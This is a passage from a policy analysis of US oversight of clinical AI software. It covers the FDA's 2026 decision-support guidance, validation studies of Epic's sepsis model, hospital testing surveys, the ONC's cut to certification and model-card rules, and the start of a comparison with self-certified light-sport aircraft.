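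Critics said that Congress had written none of this into the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways From FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) names the chairman of the Senate health committee as one of them. In January 2025 the FDA rejected a formal petition against the guidance, and a year later it loosened some of the positions it had just defended, as the National Law Review observed. The agency issued the revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA replaced the revision with a reissued version on 29 January.

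The FDA's revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) makes three main changes. The agency will not enforce its requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. It no longer treats every risk score as a specific answer. It has also relaxed its test for medical information, which now needs only accepted sources to support its relevance, rather than being the kind of information clinicians normally discuss, as the 2022 version required.

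Under the 2022 reading, a program that estimated a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test needed FDA authorisation, because its risk score made it a device. In 2026 the FDA used this program as an example of software that it will leave alone. The FDA still intends to regulate such a program if the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance.

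| Software | 2022 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat that a doctor has already diagnosed | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends one specific antibiotic from symptoms and history | Device | Device, not enforced if only that option is appropriate |
| Scores the risk of future cardiovascular events | Device | Device, not enforced |
| Scores the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
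| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |

Source: FDA guidance of 2022 and 2026. Each row assumes that the software meets the remaining conditions.

The heart score is still legally a device in 2026, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law. Until it does, nobody enforces the maker's duty to report injuries either. Without those reports, the threat of lawsuits is weaker.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

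Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Epic's chief executive has said that its records cover 54% of patients in the United States. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not cleared it.

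Hospitals could adopt the model easily because it came inside software they already used, but evidence of its performance was harder to get. The American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* quotes a passage in which the researchers who first tested the model at length wrote of an "underbelly" of confidential documents on how such products perform. The researchers blamed the spread of these models partly on "loose federal regulations".

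Those researchers, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

Such models are usually judged by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63 in Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

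The researchers then set the alarm to go off at a score of 6 or more. It went off in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alarms, about one in eight, were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of those patients, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what to count as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but said it relied on billing codes, which do not accurately show when sepsis begins. The study covered only one hospital system, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from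 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across published validations of the model's first version.

Some of this variation comes from the patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of that suspicion and appear to predict the diagnosis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones when only scores from before treatment were counted.

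### The second version

Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model in November 2022. The new version uses a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use at four large health systems. Their study covered 227,091 visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis, and ran the old version silently in the background for comparison.

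The new version was better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

Those figures still mean many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. The accuracy figures also omit patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour in hospital, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

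The score at which the alarm caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many patients the model could have caught. An FDA review would not by itself have solved this, since the right setting depends on the hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

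In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some may have had good reasons, since the old version reached 0.84 at one of the four sites. But the poor results published in 2021 and the better replacement that followed in 2022 had not led every organisation to switch nearly three years later.

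In the FDA's reading, the Cures Act never exempted sepsis alarms. The agency listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device in 2022 and again in 2026. But for some time after the 2022 guidance, there was no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool, or of a hospital switching one off because it was uncleared. In practice, the FDA was exercising enforcement discretion without announcing it.

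Firms could still seek review. In 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The tool uses 22 measurements to calculate a patient's risk over the next 24 hours. MedTech Dive reported then that hospitals were already using similar tools the agency had not reviewed. The FDA cleared a second product, from Bayesian Health, in a letter dated 30 April 2026. *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, cites a study of more than 764,000 patient encounters. In it, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the product's alerts. The study did not assign responses at random, and the patients clinicians acted on faster may have differed in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

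### How many hospitals test

The Michigan study shows that a hospital with a research department can find faults that neither the vendor nor the FDA has made public. A survey, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025), found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from their health record vendor, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

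*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from a federally funded national survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records. The table shows the share of those hospitals that reported each kind of check.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
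| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
| Performance after launch, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |

Source: Chang and colleagues.

The two sets of figures differ mainly in what they count. Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the shares of hospitals that tested most or all of their models in 2023, and well below the shares that tested at least one. The stricter measure, testing most or all models, is more useful for patient safety because the looser one includes hospitals that test a scheduling tool but not their sepsis alarm. Even the stricter measure rose between 2023 and 2024, by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. No federal rule required hospitals to run these tests before using a tool, so voluntary testing was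 common and growing.

Local testing was least common in the hospitals with the least money and staff. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report it, as were critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and serve remote areas. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in Nong's data testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models, earned higher margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals that rely on a vendor's model test less, even though they know less about how it works.

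These hospitals also use fewer models, which limits the harm. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. But the share of independent hospitals using it had risen from 31% a year earlier.

### What a hospital's answer can show

A "yes" on the survey shows only that someone at the hospital believes a test took place. A hospital could answer "yes" after a careful prospective study or after briefly reviewing the vendor's own report. The published answers do not show how many patients the test covered, what it found, or whether the hospital changed or dropped a model that performed poorly.

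The chief information officer, who may not run the tests, typically answers the survey. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI said they did not know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, 21% whether anyone had tested it for bias, and 18% whether anyone had monitored it after launch. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, so these answers suggest that some hospitals have nobody in charge of the checking. Three-quarters of hospitals reported that several groups shared responsibility for this work, which may mean either thorough oversight or unclear duties.

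The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to adjust for differences in hospital size, ownership, location and similar features. Weighting cannot correct for a hospital's attitude to testing, and hospitals that neglect testing seem less likely to respond, so the true rates are probably lower than the reported ones.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to test an alarm reliably on their own. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a year would have 33 sepsis cases if 3.3% of patients developed it, the rate in Wong's four health systems. If the alarm really catches 60% of cases, the hospital could by chance measure anywhere from about 43% to 77%. It could not tell a poor model from a good one, or check for bias between groups, since each group would have only a handful of cases. It would have to pool data with other hospitals or rely on tests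 that others have published. Michigan published its results, but most hospitals do not have to disclose theirs.

Hospital testing replaces some of what a review would do. It can be better than a review at showing how the model performs on the hospital's own patients, but it doesn't set a minimum standard, since a hospital that can't test the model can still use it. Whether patients came to more harm as a result is unknown. Makers of exempt software file no injury reports, and when a sepsis alarm fails to go off, staff may think the patient simply deteriorated quickly and not suspect the software.

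### Checking the firm instead of the product

If hospitals cannot test every tool and the FDA cannot review every update, the agency could examine the developer instead. The FDA tried this in its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, which began in 2017 with nine firms, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The FDA would assess how a firm designed, tested and monitored its software. A firm that did well could then bring lower-risk products to market with a shorter review or none, if it collected data on how they performed in use.

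This approach suits software better than most devices. A firm may update a program every few weeks, so a review of one version soon goes out of date, while the firm's habits change more slowly. But good habits do not guarantee a good product. Epic, for example, was an experienced developer with close ties to hospitals when it released its first sepsis model.

The pilot never got far enough to test that objection. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) notes that the FDA published its findings on 28 September 2022, the same day as the narrow guidance on decision support. The FDA concluded that it could not put the programme fully into practice under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. It had only been able to try the idea on a small number of products, which still had to go through an existing route to market. The pilot ended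 because of these legal limits and left little evidence about whether certified firms make safer software.

### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading medical scans, made a narrower proposal. Through a consultancy, it asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) clearance: software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them, analyses images, or moves urgent scans up the queue. None of this software can use the Cures Act exemption, because it analyses medical images.

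The partial exemption would have covered only firms that already had clearance for a similar product and had a plan to monitor the new one after sale (Serebrov, 2026, *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*). Firms could still have chosen the ordinary route. The law already allows the FDA to exempt a Class II device when other controls can reasonably assure its safety. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a blog on medical regulation, the proposal was better grounded in law and more explicit about safeguards than earlier attempts.

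The case for exemption rests partly on volume. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, according to *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Many closely resemble others on the market, and each one takes reviewers' time. There is also doubt about how much review reveals. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, writes that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices cleared by the end of 2025. He also cites an analysis in which most public summaries of 510(k) clearances lacked details of study design, sample size and patient demographics. If review requires so little evidence, a good monitoring plan might protect patients better.

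Craige, however, uses these facts to argue for more disclosure, and the radiologists who commented on the petition were sceptical of lighter review. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements, so a firm with clearance for one tool could release another that used a different design and different data. The society added that developers train most imaging models on past records alone and that prospective trials remain rare, so a firm's earlier clearance is weak evidence of how its next model will perform on new patients.

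The FDA received more than 45 comments and rejected the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency's main reasons were that the performance of such devices varies, false results can harm patients, and monitoring after sale has limits. The agency also held that earlier clearances of similar devices do not remove the need to review new ones.

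The point about monitoring is the strongest of these. If a scan-reading program misses a small tumour, the patient may not learn of it for a year or more, and the doctor may blame the disease or the radiologist. Nobody would file a report about the software. A monitoring plan can find such errors only if someone compares the program's readings with later diagnoses, which is slow and expensive. Pre-market testing uses scans for which the diagnosis is already known, so testers can count missed tumours before any patient depends on the program.

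## Electronic health record certification and its reduction in 2026

Much of the software that Congress removed from FDA oversight reaches hospitals as part of an electronic health record, and record systems have their own certification programme. Its tests are narrower than an FDA review. They cover whether a system can perform certain functions, such as encrypting passwords or checking a new prescription against a patient's allergies, but not whether those functions improve patients' health. From January 2025 the programme also required vendors to explain the predictive tools they supplied. In October 2026 ONC ended that requirement and shortened the list of tests.

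### How a record system gets its certificate

The programme dates from a 2009 law that paid doctors and hospitals to give up paper charts. Congress made the money conditional on certified software, so that public funds would not buy systems that lacked basic functions. A vendor gets its certificate in four steps:

1. The vendor chooses which of ONC's criteria its product will meet. Each criterion describes one function or practice, and there were 60 of them before the 2026 rule.
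2. A laboratory that ONC has authorised tests the product, mostly by following published procedures.
3. A certification body, also authorised by ONC, reviews the results, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public list.
4. The certification body then polices the certificate. It follows up complaints, can check how the product works at a customer's site, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product falls short.

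Vendors pay for testing and certification, which gives laboratories and certifiers a commercial reason to be lenient, although ONC can revoke their authority.

A vendor may lawfully sell a system without a certificate, but its customers would lose money by using it. *Unveiling Progress*, an article from Drummond Group, which tests and certifies these products, explains that customers need software that meets a core set of criteria to satisfy Medicare's requirements on record systems. A hospital that does not meet these requirements loses three-quarters of its annual rise in Medicare payment rates. If the rise is 3% and Medicare pays the hospital $100 million a year for inpatient care, the penalty is $2.25 million.

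By late 2023, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. ONC could therefore change most of the country's record systems by adding a criterion, and deleting one affects just as many.

### Certificates without the required evidence

One criterion, safety-enhanced design, deals with confusing screens, which can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug or dose. The vendor must design the riskier functions around the people who will use them, test the finished functions with users, and report the results.

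*Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (Ratwani, Benda, Hettinger and colleagues, 2015), published in the medical journal JAMA, examined those reports and found them for 41 of the 50 vendors with the most users in the federal payment programme. The criterion required vendors to state which design process they followed, but 14 of the 41 were certified without doing so. Twenty-six had tested their products with fewer than the 15 people that usability experts recommended, and only nine had tested with at least 15 people who had a clinical background.

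The certifiers were clearly at fault for the 14 missing statements, but not for the small samples, because ONC set no minimum until its next edition of the criteria, issued in October 2015, which required at least ten participants for each function. Ratwani and colleagues did not measure how usable the products were, and a vendor could have followed a good process without writing it down. They did show that a certificate was weak evidence that anyone had tested a product properly, but they could show this only because the programme made vendors' reports public.

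### How the certificate made vendors liable

Certification also gave the government a way to punish vendors that lied. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its loss from anyone who causes it to pay a false claim. If a vendor gets its software certified by concealing that it lacks a required function, a doctor may buy the software and report to Medicare, in good faith, that it is certified. Medicare then pays the doctor money it would not otherwise have paid, and the vendor is liable for the loss.

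The Department of Justice reached three large settlements on this theory. Each also covered allegations that the vendor had paid customers to recommend its products, so the amounts do not reflect the certification claims alone. Such settlements resolve allegations without a court finding that they were true.

| Vendor | Year | Amount | What the government said the vendor did to get its certificate |
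|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | 2017 | $155 million | Programmed in only the 16 drug codes that the test required, instead of the ability to look up any drug code |
| Greenway Health | 2019 | $57.25 million | Altered the software it submitted for testing so that it appeared to use the required medical vocabulary |
| NextGen Healthcare | 2023 | $31 million | Passed the test with the help of an extra product, although the version it sold lacked some required functions |

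Source: US Department of Justice.

In each case, the government alleged that the vendor had prepared something specifically for the test. Vendors can do this because the test procedures are published. A vendor that knows which 16 drugs the laboratory will look up can pass without building the function, which is why the laboratory's test did not catch any of the three vendors.

The eClinicalWorks case began with a whistleblower, a software technician who had worked with the product in New York City. The technician received about $30 million under the False Claims Act, which allows private people to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. The government alleged that the software sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for dangerous drug interactions.

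These cases avoid two weaknesses of ordinary injury lawsuits. A patient who sues must show that the software caused the injury, which is difficult when a doctor, a nurse and a disease were also involved. The government has to show only that the vendor's false statement led it to pay. The damages also depend on Medicare's payments, so they can be large even if nobody can trace an injury to the software. In the eClinicalWorks settlement, the company's three founders shared liability for nearly the whole sum, which limits the judgment-proof problem, where a company lacks the assets to pay what it owes.

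When ONC removes a criterion, developers no longer have to state that their software meets it, and a case like the one against NextGen depends on that statement being false. The government alleged that NextGen's software could not record some vital signs as the criteria required. Had ONC already removed that criterion, the software could have had the same gap, but NextGen would have had no reason to say anything false to its certifier about it. A hospital could still sue for breach of contract or misleading sales claims, and a patient could still sue over an injury, but each would have to find the fault and pay for the case, with much less money at stake.

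Replacing a test with an attestation, the vendor's own formal statement that it complies, keeps some of the threat of a lawsuit, which deleting the requirement removes. Nobody checks the product beforehand, but the government still relies on the vendor's statement, and a false one can lead to a False Claims Act case. The government would have to prove that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay, a condition the Supreme Court stressed in 2016. A vendor could argue that Medicare would have paid regardless of how the vendor tested its screens.

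### The model-card rule

A model card is a standard disclosure of how an AI model was built, tested and meant to be used. ONC made a version of it compulsory in its HTI-1 rule, published on 9 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Vendors had until 1 January 2025 to comply. Drummond Group explains that vendors did not have to supply predictive tools, but those that did took on the extra duties.

The rule listed 31 items, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic groups them roughly as follows:

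- who built the tool and who paid for it
- the tool's intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data from which it learned
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The vendor had to make this information available to users inside the software and keep it up to date. It also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool, including the risk that a model becomes less accurate as patients and medical practice change. Certifiers could audit this work.

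HTI-1 required vendors to disclose what they knew about a tool's performance but set no minimum accuracy. A vendor could keep its certificate even if it disclosed that nobody had tested the tool on outside data. A model card for Epic's first sepsis model would have shown hospitals the vendor's own accuracy figures, not the much lower one that researchers later measured in Michigan. But every hospital could have compared its own results with the vendor's figures, and would have known the definition of sepsis and the inputs behind them. The Michigan researchers had to work out much of this for themselves.

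The item about funding also had a precedent. In 2020 Practice Fusion, another vendor of health records, agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using alerts in its software to influence how doctors prescribed pain medicine. Doctors who saw the alerts had no way of knowing who had paid for them, although the alerts were not a predictive model of the kind HTI-1 covered.

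### From 34 deletions to 14

On 29 December 2025, just under a year after the model-card duty took effect, ONC (then called ASTP/ONC) proposed cutting back the programme. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 criteria for removal and seven for revision, which would have left 19 of the 60 unchanged. The 34 included all 13 privacy and security criteria, among them access control, encryption, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and audit logs. Another eight concerned design and performance, and the rest covered functions such as family health history, lists of implanted devices and reporting to cancer registries.

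Comments were due by 27 February 2026. The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October, removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC decided against deleting 20 criteria it had proposed to remove, 13 of which cover privacy and security.

| Requirement | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
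|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security (13 criteria) | Remove all | Kept |
| Quality management: the vendor reports the quality-control system it used to build the software | Remove | Kept |
| Safety-enhanced design | Remove | Kept, with attestation in place of usability testing |
| Model cards and risk management for predictive tools | Remove | Removed |
| All 60 criteria | 34 removed, 7 revised | 14 removed, 7 revised |

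Sources: ASTP/ONC for the proposal; Pennic and Gayed for the final rule.

The report of a change to safety-enhanced design comes from *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that relies for this point on the trade site that published Pennic's article. If the report is correct, the criterion remains in name, but vendors may stop producing the evidence that Ratwani and colleagues examined, because a vendor that only has to state that it tested its screens with users has less reason to write up how many people took part or whether any of them were doctors.

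The final rule also loosens checks on products already in use. Gayed reports that vendors no longer have to file formal annual plans for testing their certified products in real settings. They still report results, but only for the interfaces that other programs use to exchange data with the record system. Thirteen of the 21 changes take effect on 28 December 2026, seven on 1 January 2027 and one in 2030.

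HHS values the savings at $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of $108.1 million a year, starting in 2027 and continuing forever, at a discount rate of 7% (108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544). The eCQI Resource Center, a government website on quality measurement, put the proposal's savings at $1.53 billion, including 1.4 million hours of developers' time in the first year. The estimate therefore rose slightly even though HHS dropped 20 of the 34 proposed deletions.

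Unless ONC changed its method, the criteria it decided to keep must cost vendors very little. This is plausible for security, since most vendors would encrypt data even without a certificate. Low costs also weaken the case for proposing to delete those criteria. HHS projects no new compliance costs for developers, but hospitals that still want the information on the model cards will need staff time to get it.

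### The agency's reasons and the replies

ONC justified the whole package by saying it wants the programme to concentrate on FHIR, a modern standard for exchanging health data that lets outside programs read a patient's record. It describes many of the older criteria as tied to particular functions and a burden on vendors' time. It expects cheaper certification to bring new vendors into the market and give hospitals more choice. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, adds that the agency thought market forces or other rules could better handle the matters it was dropping.

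The other rules on security were those under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a commentary by another law firm, reports that ONC considered the security functions widely adopted, required by HIPAA, or both. But HIPAA puts most of the duty on the hospital or practice that holds the records. A hospital can meet that duty only if its software has the necessary functions, and the certificate showed that it did.

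According to Gayed, health care providers warned in their comments that the proposed deletions would leave them to verify the security functions themselves, and that vendors might drop some functions to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to write security requirements into a contract. Most commenters on the security criteria opposed removing them, and ONC kept all 13.

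ONC defended removing the safety-enhanced design requirement by saying that the underlying practices were already widespread and that few people used the published reports. The evidence that the practices had spread is thin. In 2015, several years after the requirement took effect, fewer than a quarter of the vendors in Ratwani's sample had tested their products with at least 15 clinicians. Few people may have read the reports, but a handful of researchers who did found that certifiers were not enforcing the rule.

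ONC still chose to delete the model card requirement, although Nonalgorithmic notes that a large majority of commenters opposed that deletion too. The agency cited clinicians' lack of interest in the cards and argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Gayed reports that ONC had also seen no benefits large enough to justify the cost, and that it thought the burden fell on a fairly small group of vendors. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

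The lack of visible benefits is weak evidence for deleting the cards, because they had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC drew up its proposal. A hospital committee that received its first cards in 2025 would barely have had time to use them in a purchase, let alone compare a tool's promised performance with a year of results. The small number of vendors is also a poor argument for deletion. Epic alone holds records for well over half of American patients, so a rule that binds only a few firms can still protect most people.

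The FDA is also reducing its review of algorithms, which weakens the argument that it is responsible for them. Under its January 2026 guidance, a tool that scores a patient's long-term heart risk can reach a hospital without FDA review, and from late December it will not need a model card either. The nondiscrimination rule still applies to hospitals, clinicians and insurers, but not to the firms that write the software. It requires reasonable efforts to avoid discrimination by decision tools, and does not cover a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. To comply, a hospital would need to know which patients the developer trained the model on, and that information was on the model card.

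Gayed, who favours the rule, thinks ONC kept federal security requirements because buyers cannot easily verify security, and let the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But buyers can check some security functions fairly easily. For example, anyone who logs in can see whether the system asks for a second proof of identity. Hospitals cannot see the data used to train a model unless the vendor discloses them. If difficulty of verification were the test, the case for federal model card requirements would be at least as strong as the case for requiring multi-factor authentication.

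A better defence of ONC's choice is that a hospital can measure a model's accuracy on its own patients without knowing how the vendor built it, and this is more informative than a vendor's summary of results from elsewhere. By 2024, most hospitals that used predictive tools reported testing the accuracy of most or all of them. This defence works for large hospitals but not for small ones, which test less and see too few cases to get a reliable answer.

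The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had dropped some proposals the association had raised concerns about, though it did not say which ones. Established vendors have already paid to meet the old criteria, so they save less than newcomers do when criteria are removed, and they may face more competition as a result. An industry's lukewarm response to deregulation therefore does not prove that the old rules protected patients.

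### Whether vendors will keep what they no longer have to provide

ONC predicted in its proposal that vendors would keep established functions because their customers want them. The rule has not taken effect, so there are no results yet. There are reasons to expect the prediction to hold for some functions and fail for others.

Customer demand can preserve a function only if customers can tell when it is gone, so it is most likely to protect functions that users see every day. If a vendor removed the screen for family health history, doctors would notice at once and complain. Removing a working feature also costs money, so a vendor with thousands of customers would probably leave it alone. Hospitals would be much slower to notice if the vendor stopped monitoring a sepsis model for declining accuracy, because the score would still appear on the screen as before.

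Model cards fall somewhere between these cases. Vendors have already built the screens and can leave them in place at little cost, but updating them whenever the model changes is expensive. A vendor might keep displaying its 2026 card after replacing the model, and a hospital that relied on the old card could be worse off than one with no card.

The prediction also concerns established functions, and therefore established vendors. ONC hopes the lighter programme will attract new vendors, which have no old functions to keep and will build what they think customers will pay for. If more firms do enter, a growing share of record systems will come from firms that never had to meet the deleted criteria, and the behaviour of Epic or Oracle will become less representative of the market as a whole.

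A test could start from ONC's public list of certified products, which records which products met each criterion while it was in force. Researchers could save a copy from before the change and look for the same functions in those products two or three years later. Certifiers will stop recording whether a product has a function once the criterion is gone, so researchers would have to look at manuals, ask customers or try the software. Vendors are more likely to let a function decay over several updates than to remove it in January 2027, so a survey in the first year would probably find nearly everything in place and make the prediction look better than it is.

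The best source on model cards is the national hospital survey that Chang and colleagues analysed. Its 2023 and 2024 rounds came before the cards were compulsory, its 2025 and 2026 rounds fall in the two years when they were, and later rounds will come after the requirement ends. If the cards helped hospitals check their tools, local testing should have risen faster in 2025 and 2026 and should slow or fall from 2027. Testing was already growing before 2025, so researchers would have to compare any later change with that trend before crediting the cards.

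The comparison between hospitals may be more useful than the overall trend. Large hospital systems can demand the same information in their contracts, but small ones often cannot. If ONC is right about the market, the gap in testing between them should not widen after 2026. The survey would be more useful if it also asked whether the vendor had provided the tool's performance figures, and whether those figures described the version the hospital was using.

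For safety-enhanced design, a researcher could repeat the 2015 study using usability reports from before and after the change, provided that vendors still publish them. If they stop, the researcher could test the software directly. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation founded by large employers, already runs a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients and see whether their system gives a warning. This test measures whether a safety function works, which certification often did not. The results reflect each hospital's settings as well as the vendor's design, so a fall in scores would need further investigation.

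Harm to patients will be harder to measure than any of this, because vendors of exempt software file no injury reports. Records of how often staff overrule a tool are a partial substitute. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log the alerts clinicians override and the decisions they reverse, and cites a Medicare pilot programme to show what such records can reveal. In the pilot, private firms use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

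The firms in the pilot earn part of their pay from the savings from denied requests, so the AI's errors may not be typical of tools that hospitals buy for treating patients. The public learned of the figures because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records. Public records laws do not cover a private hospital's logs, so researchers could use them only if the hospital agreed to share them.

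## Makers certifying their own products: light-sport aircraft and electrical goods

Since 2004, American makers of small aircraft have been able to declare that their own products meet a standard, much as ONC now reportedly lets health record vendors do for usability testing. The results are easier to see with aircraft than with record software because government investigators examine fatal crashes and publish their findings.

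### What the maker promises

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally approves an aircraft's design, by issuing a type certificate, and separately approves its production. The FAA's *Certification of Aircraft and Airmen for the Operation of Light-Sport Aircraft* (2004) created a category that needs neither approval. A light-sport aeroplane could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (1,430 if it operated on water), carry two people and fly at up to 120 knots (about 138 miles per hour) in level flight.

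The rule freed some makers from type certification, but it also imposed requirements on aircraft that had none. Many owners were already flying overweight or two-seat versions of ultralights, the tiny aircraft that the FAA barely regulates, and nobody had built these versions to any standard.

A maker of ready-to-fly light-sport aircraft goes through these steps:

1. It designs the aircraft to standards from ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. The main one covers strength, handling and performance.
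2. It sets up a quality assurance programme, describes it in a manual and keeps a quality record for every aircraft it builds, as ASTM (2010) requires.
3. It tests each aircraft on the ground and in the air.
4. It signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft, on FAA Form 8130-15. The statement must name the revision of the standard that the maker used, as the FAA (2022) reminded manufacturers. The maker also promises to correct safety problems after sale and to open its factory to the FAA on request.
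5. An FAA inspector, or a private person whom the agency has authorised, issues an airworthiness certificate for that one aircraft without reviewing the design.

If a fault appears later, the maker must issue a safety directive, and owners of its light-sport aircraft must follow it. The FAA chose not to issue its own mandatory repair orders for these aircraft, except for parts such as engines that hold a type certificate.

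The standards come from ASTM committee F37, which formed in 2002 at the FAA's request. By ASTM's count, the committee had more than 200 members, including aircraft makers, pilots, instructors and FAA staff. No single maker can rewrite the standards, which gives them some independence that AI companies' safety frameworks lack. But makers vote on rules that they will have to pay to meet.

### What inspectors found at the factories

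Between September 2008 and March 2009, FAA teams visited 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors of light-sport aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Finds Self-Certification Process Effective For LSA*, two inspectors spent about eight hours at each company to see how the system was working, not to audit any one firm.

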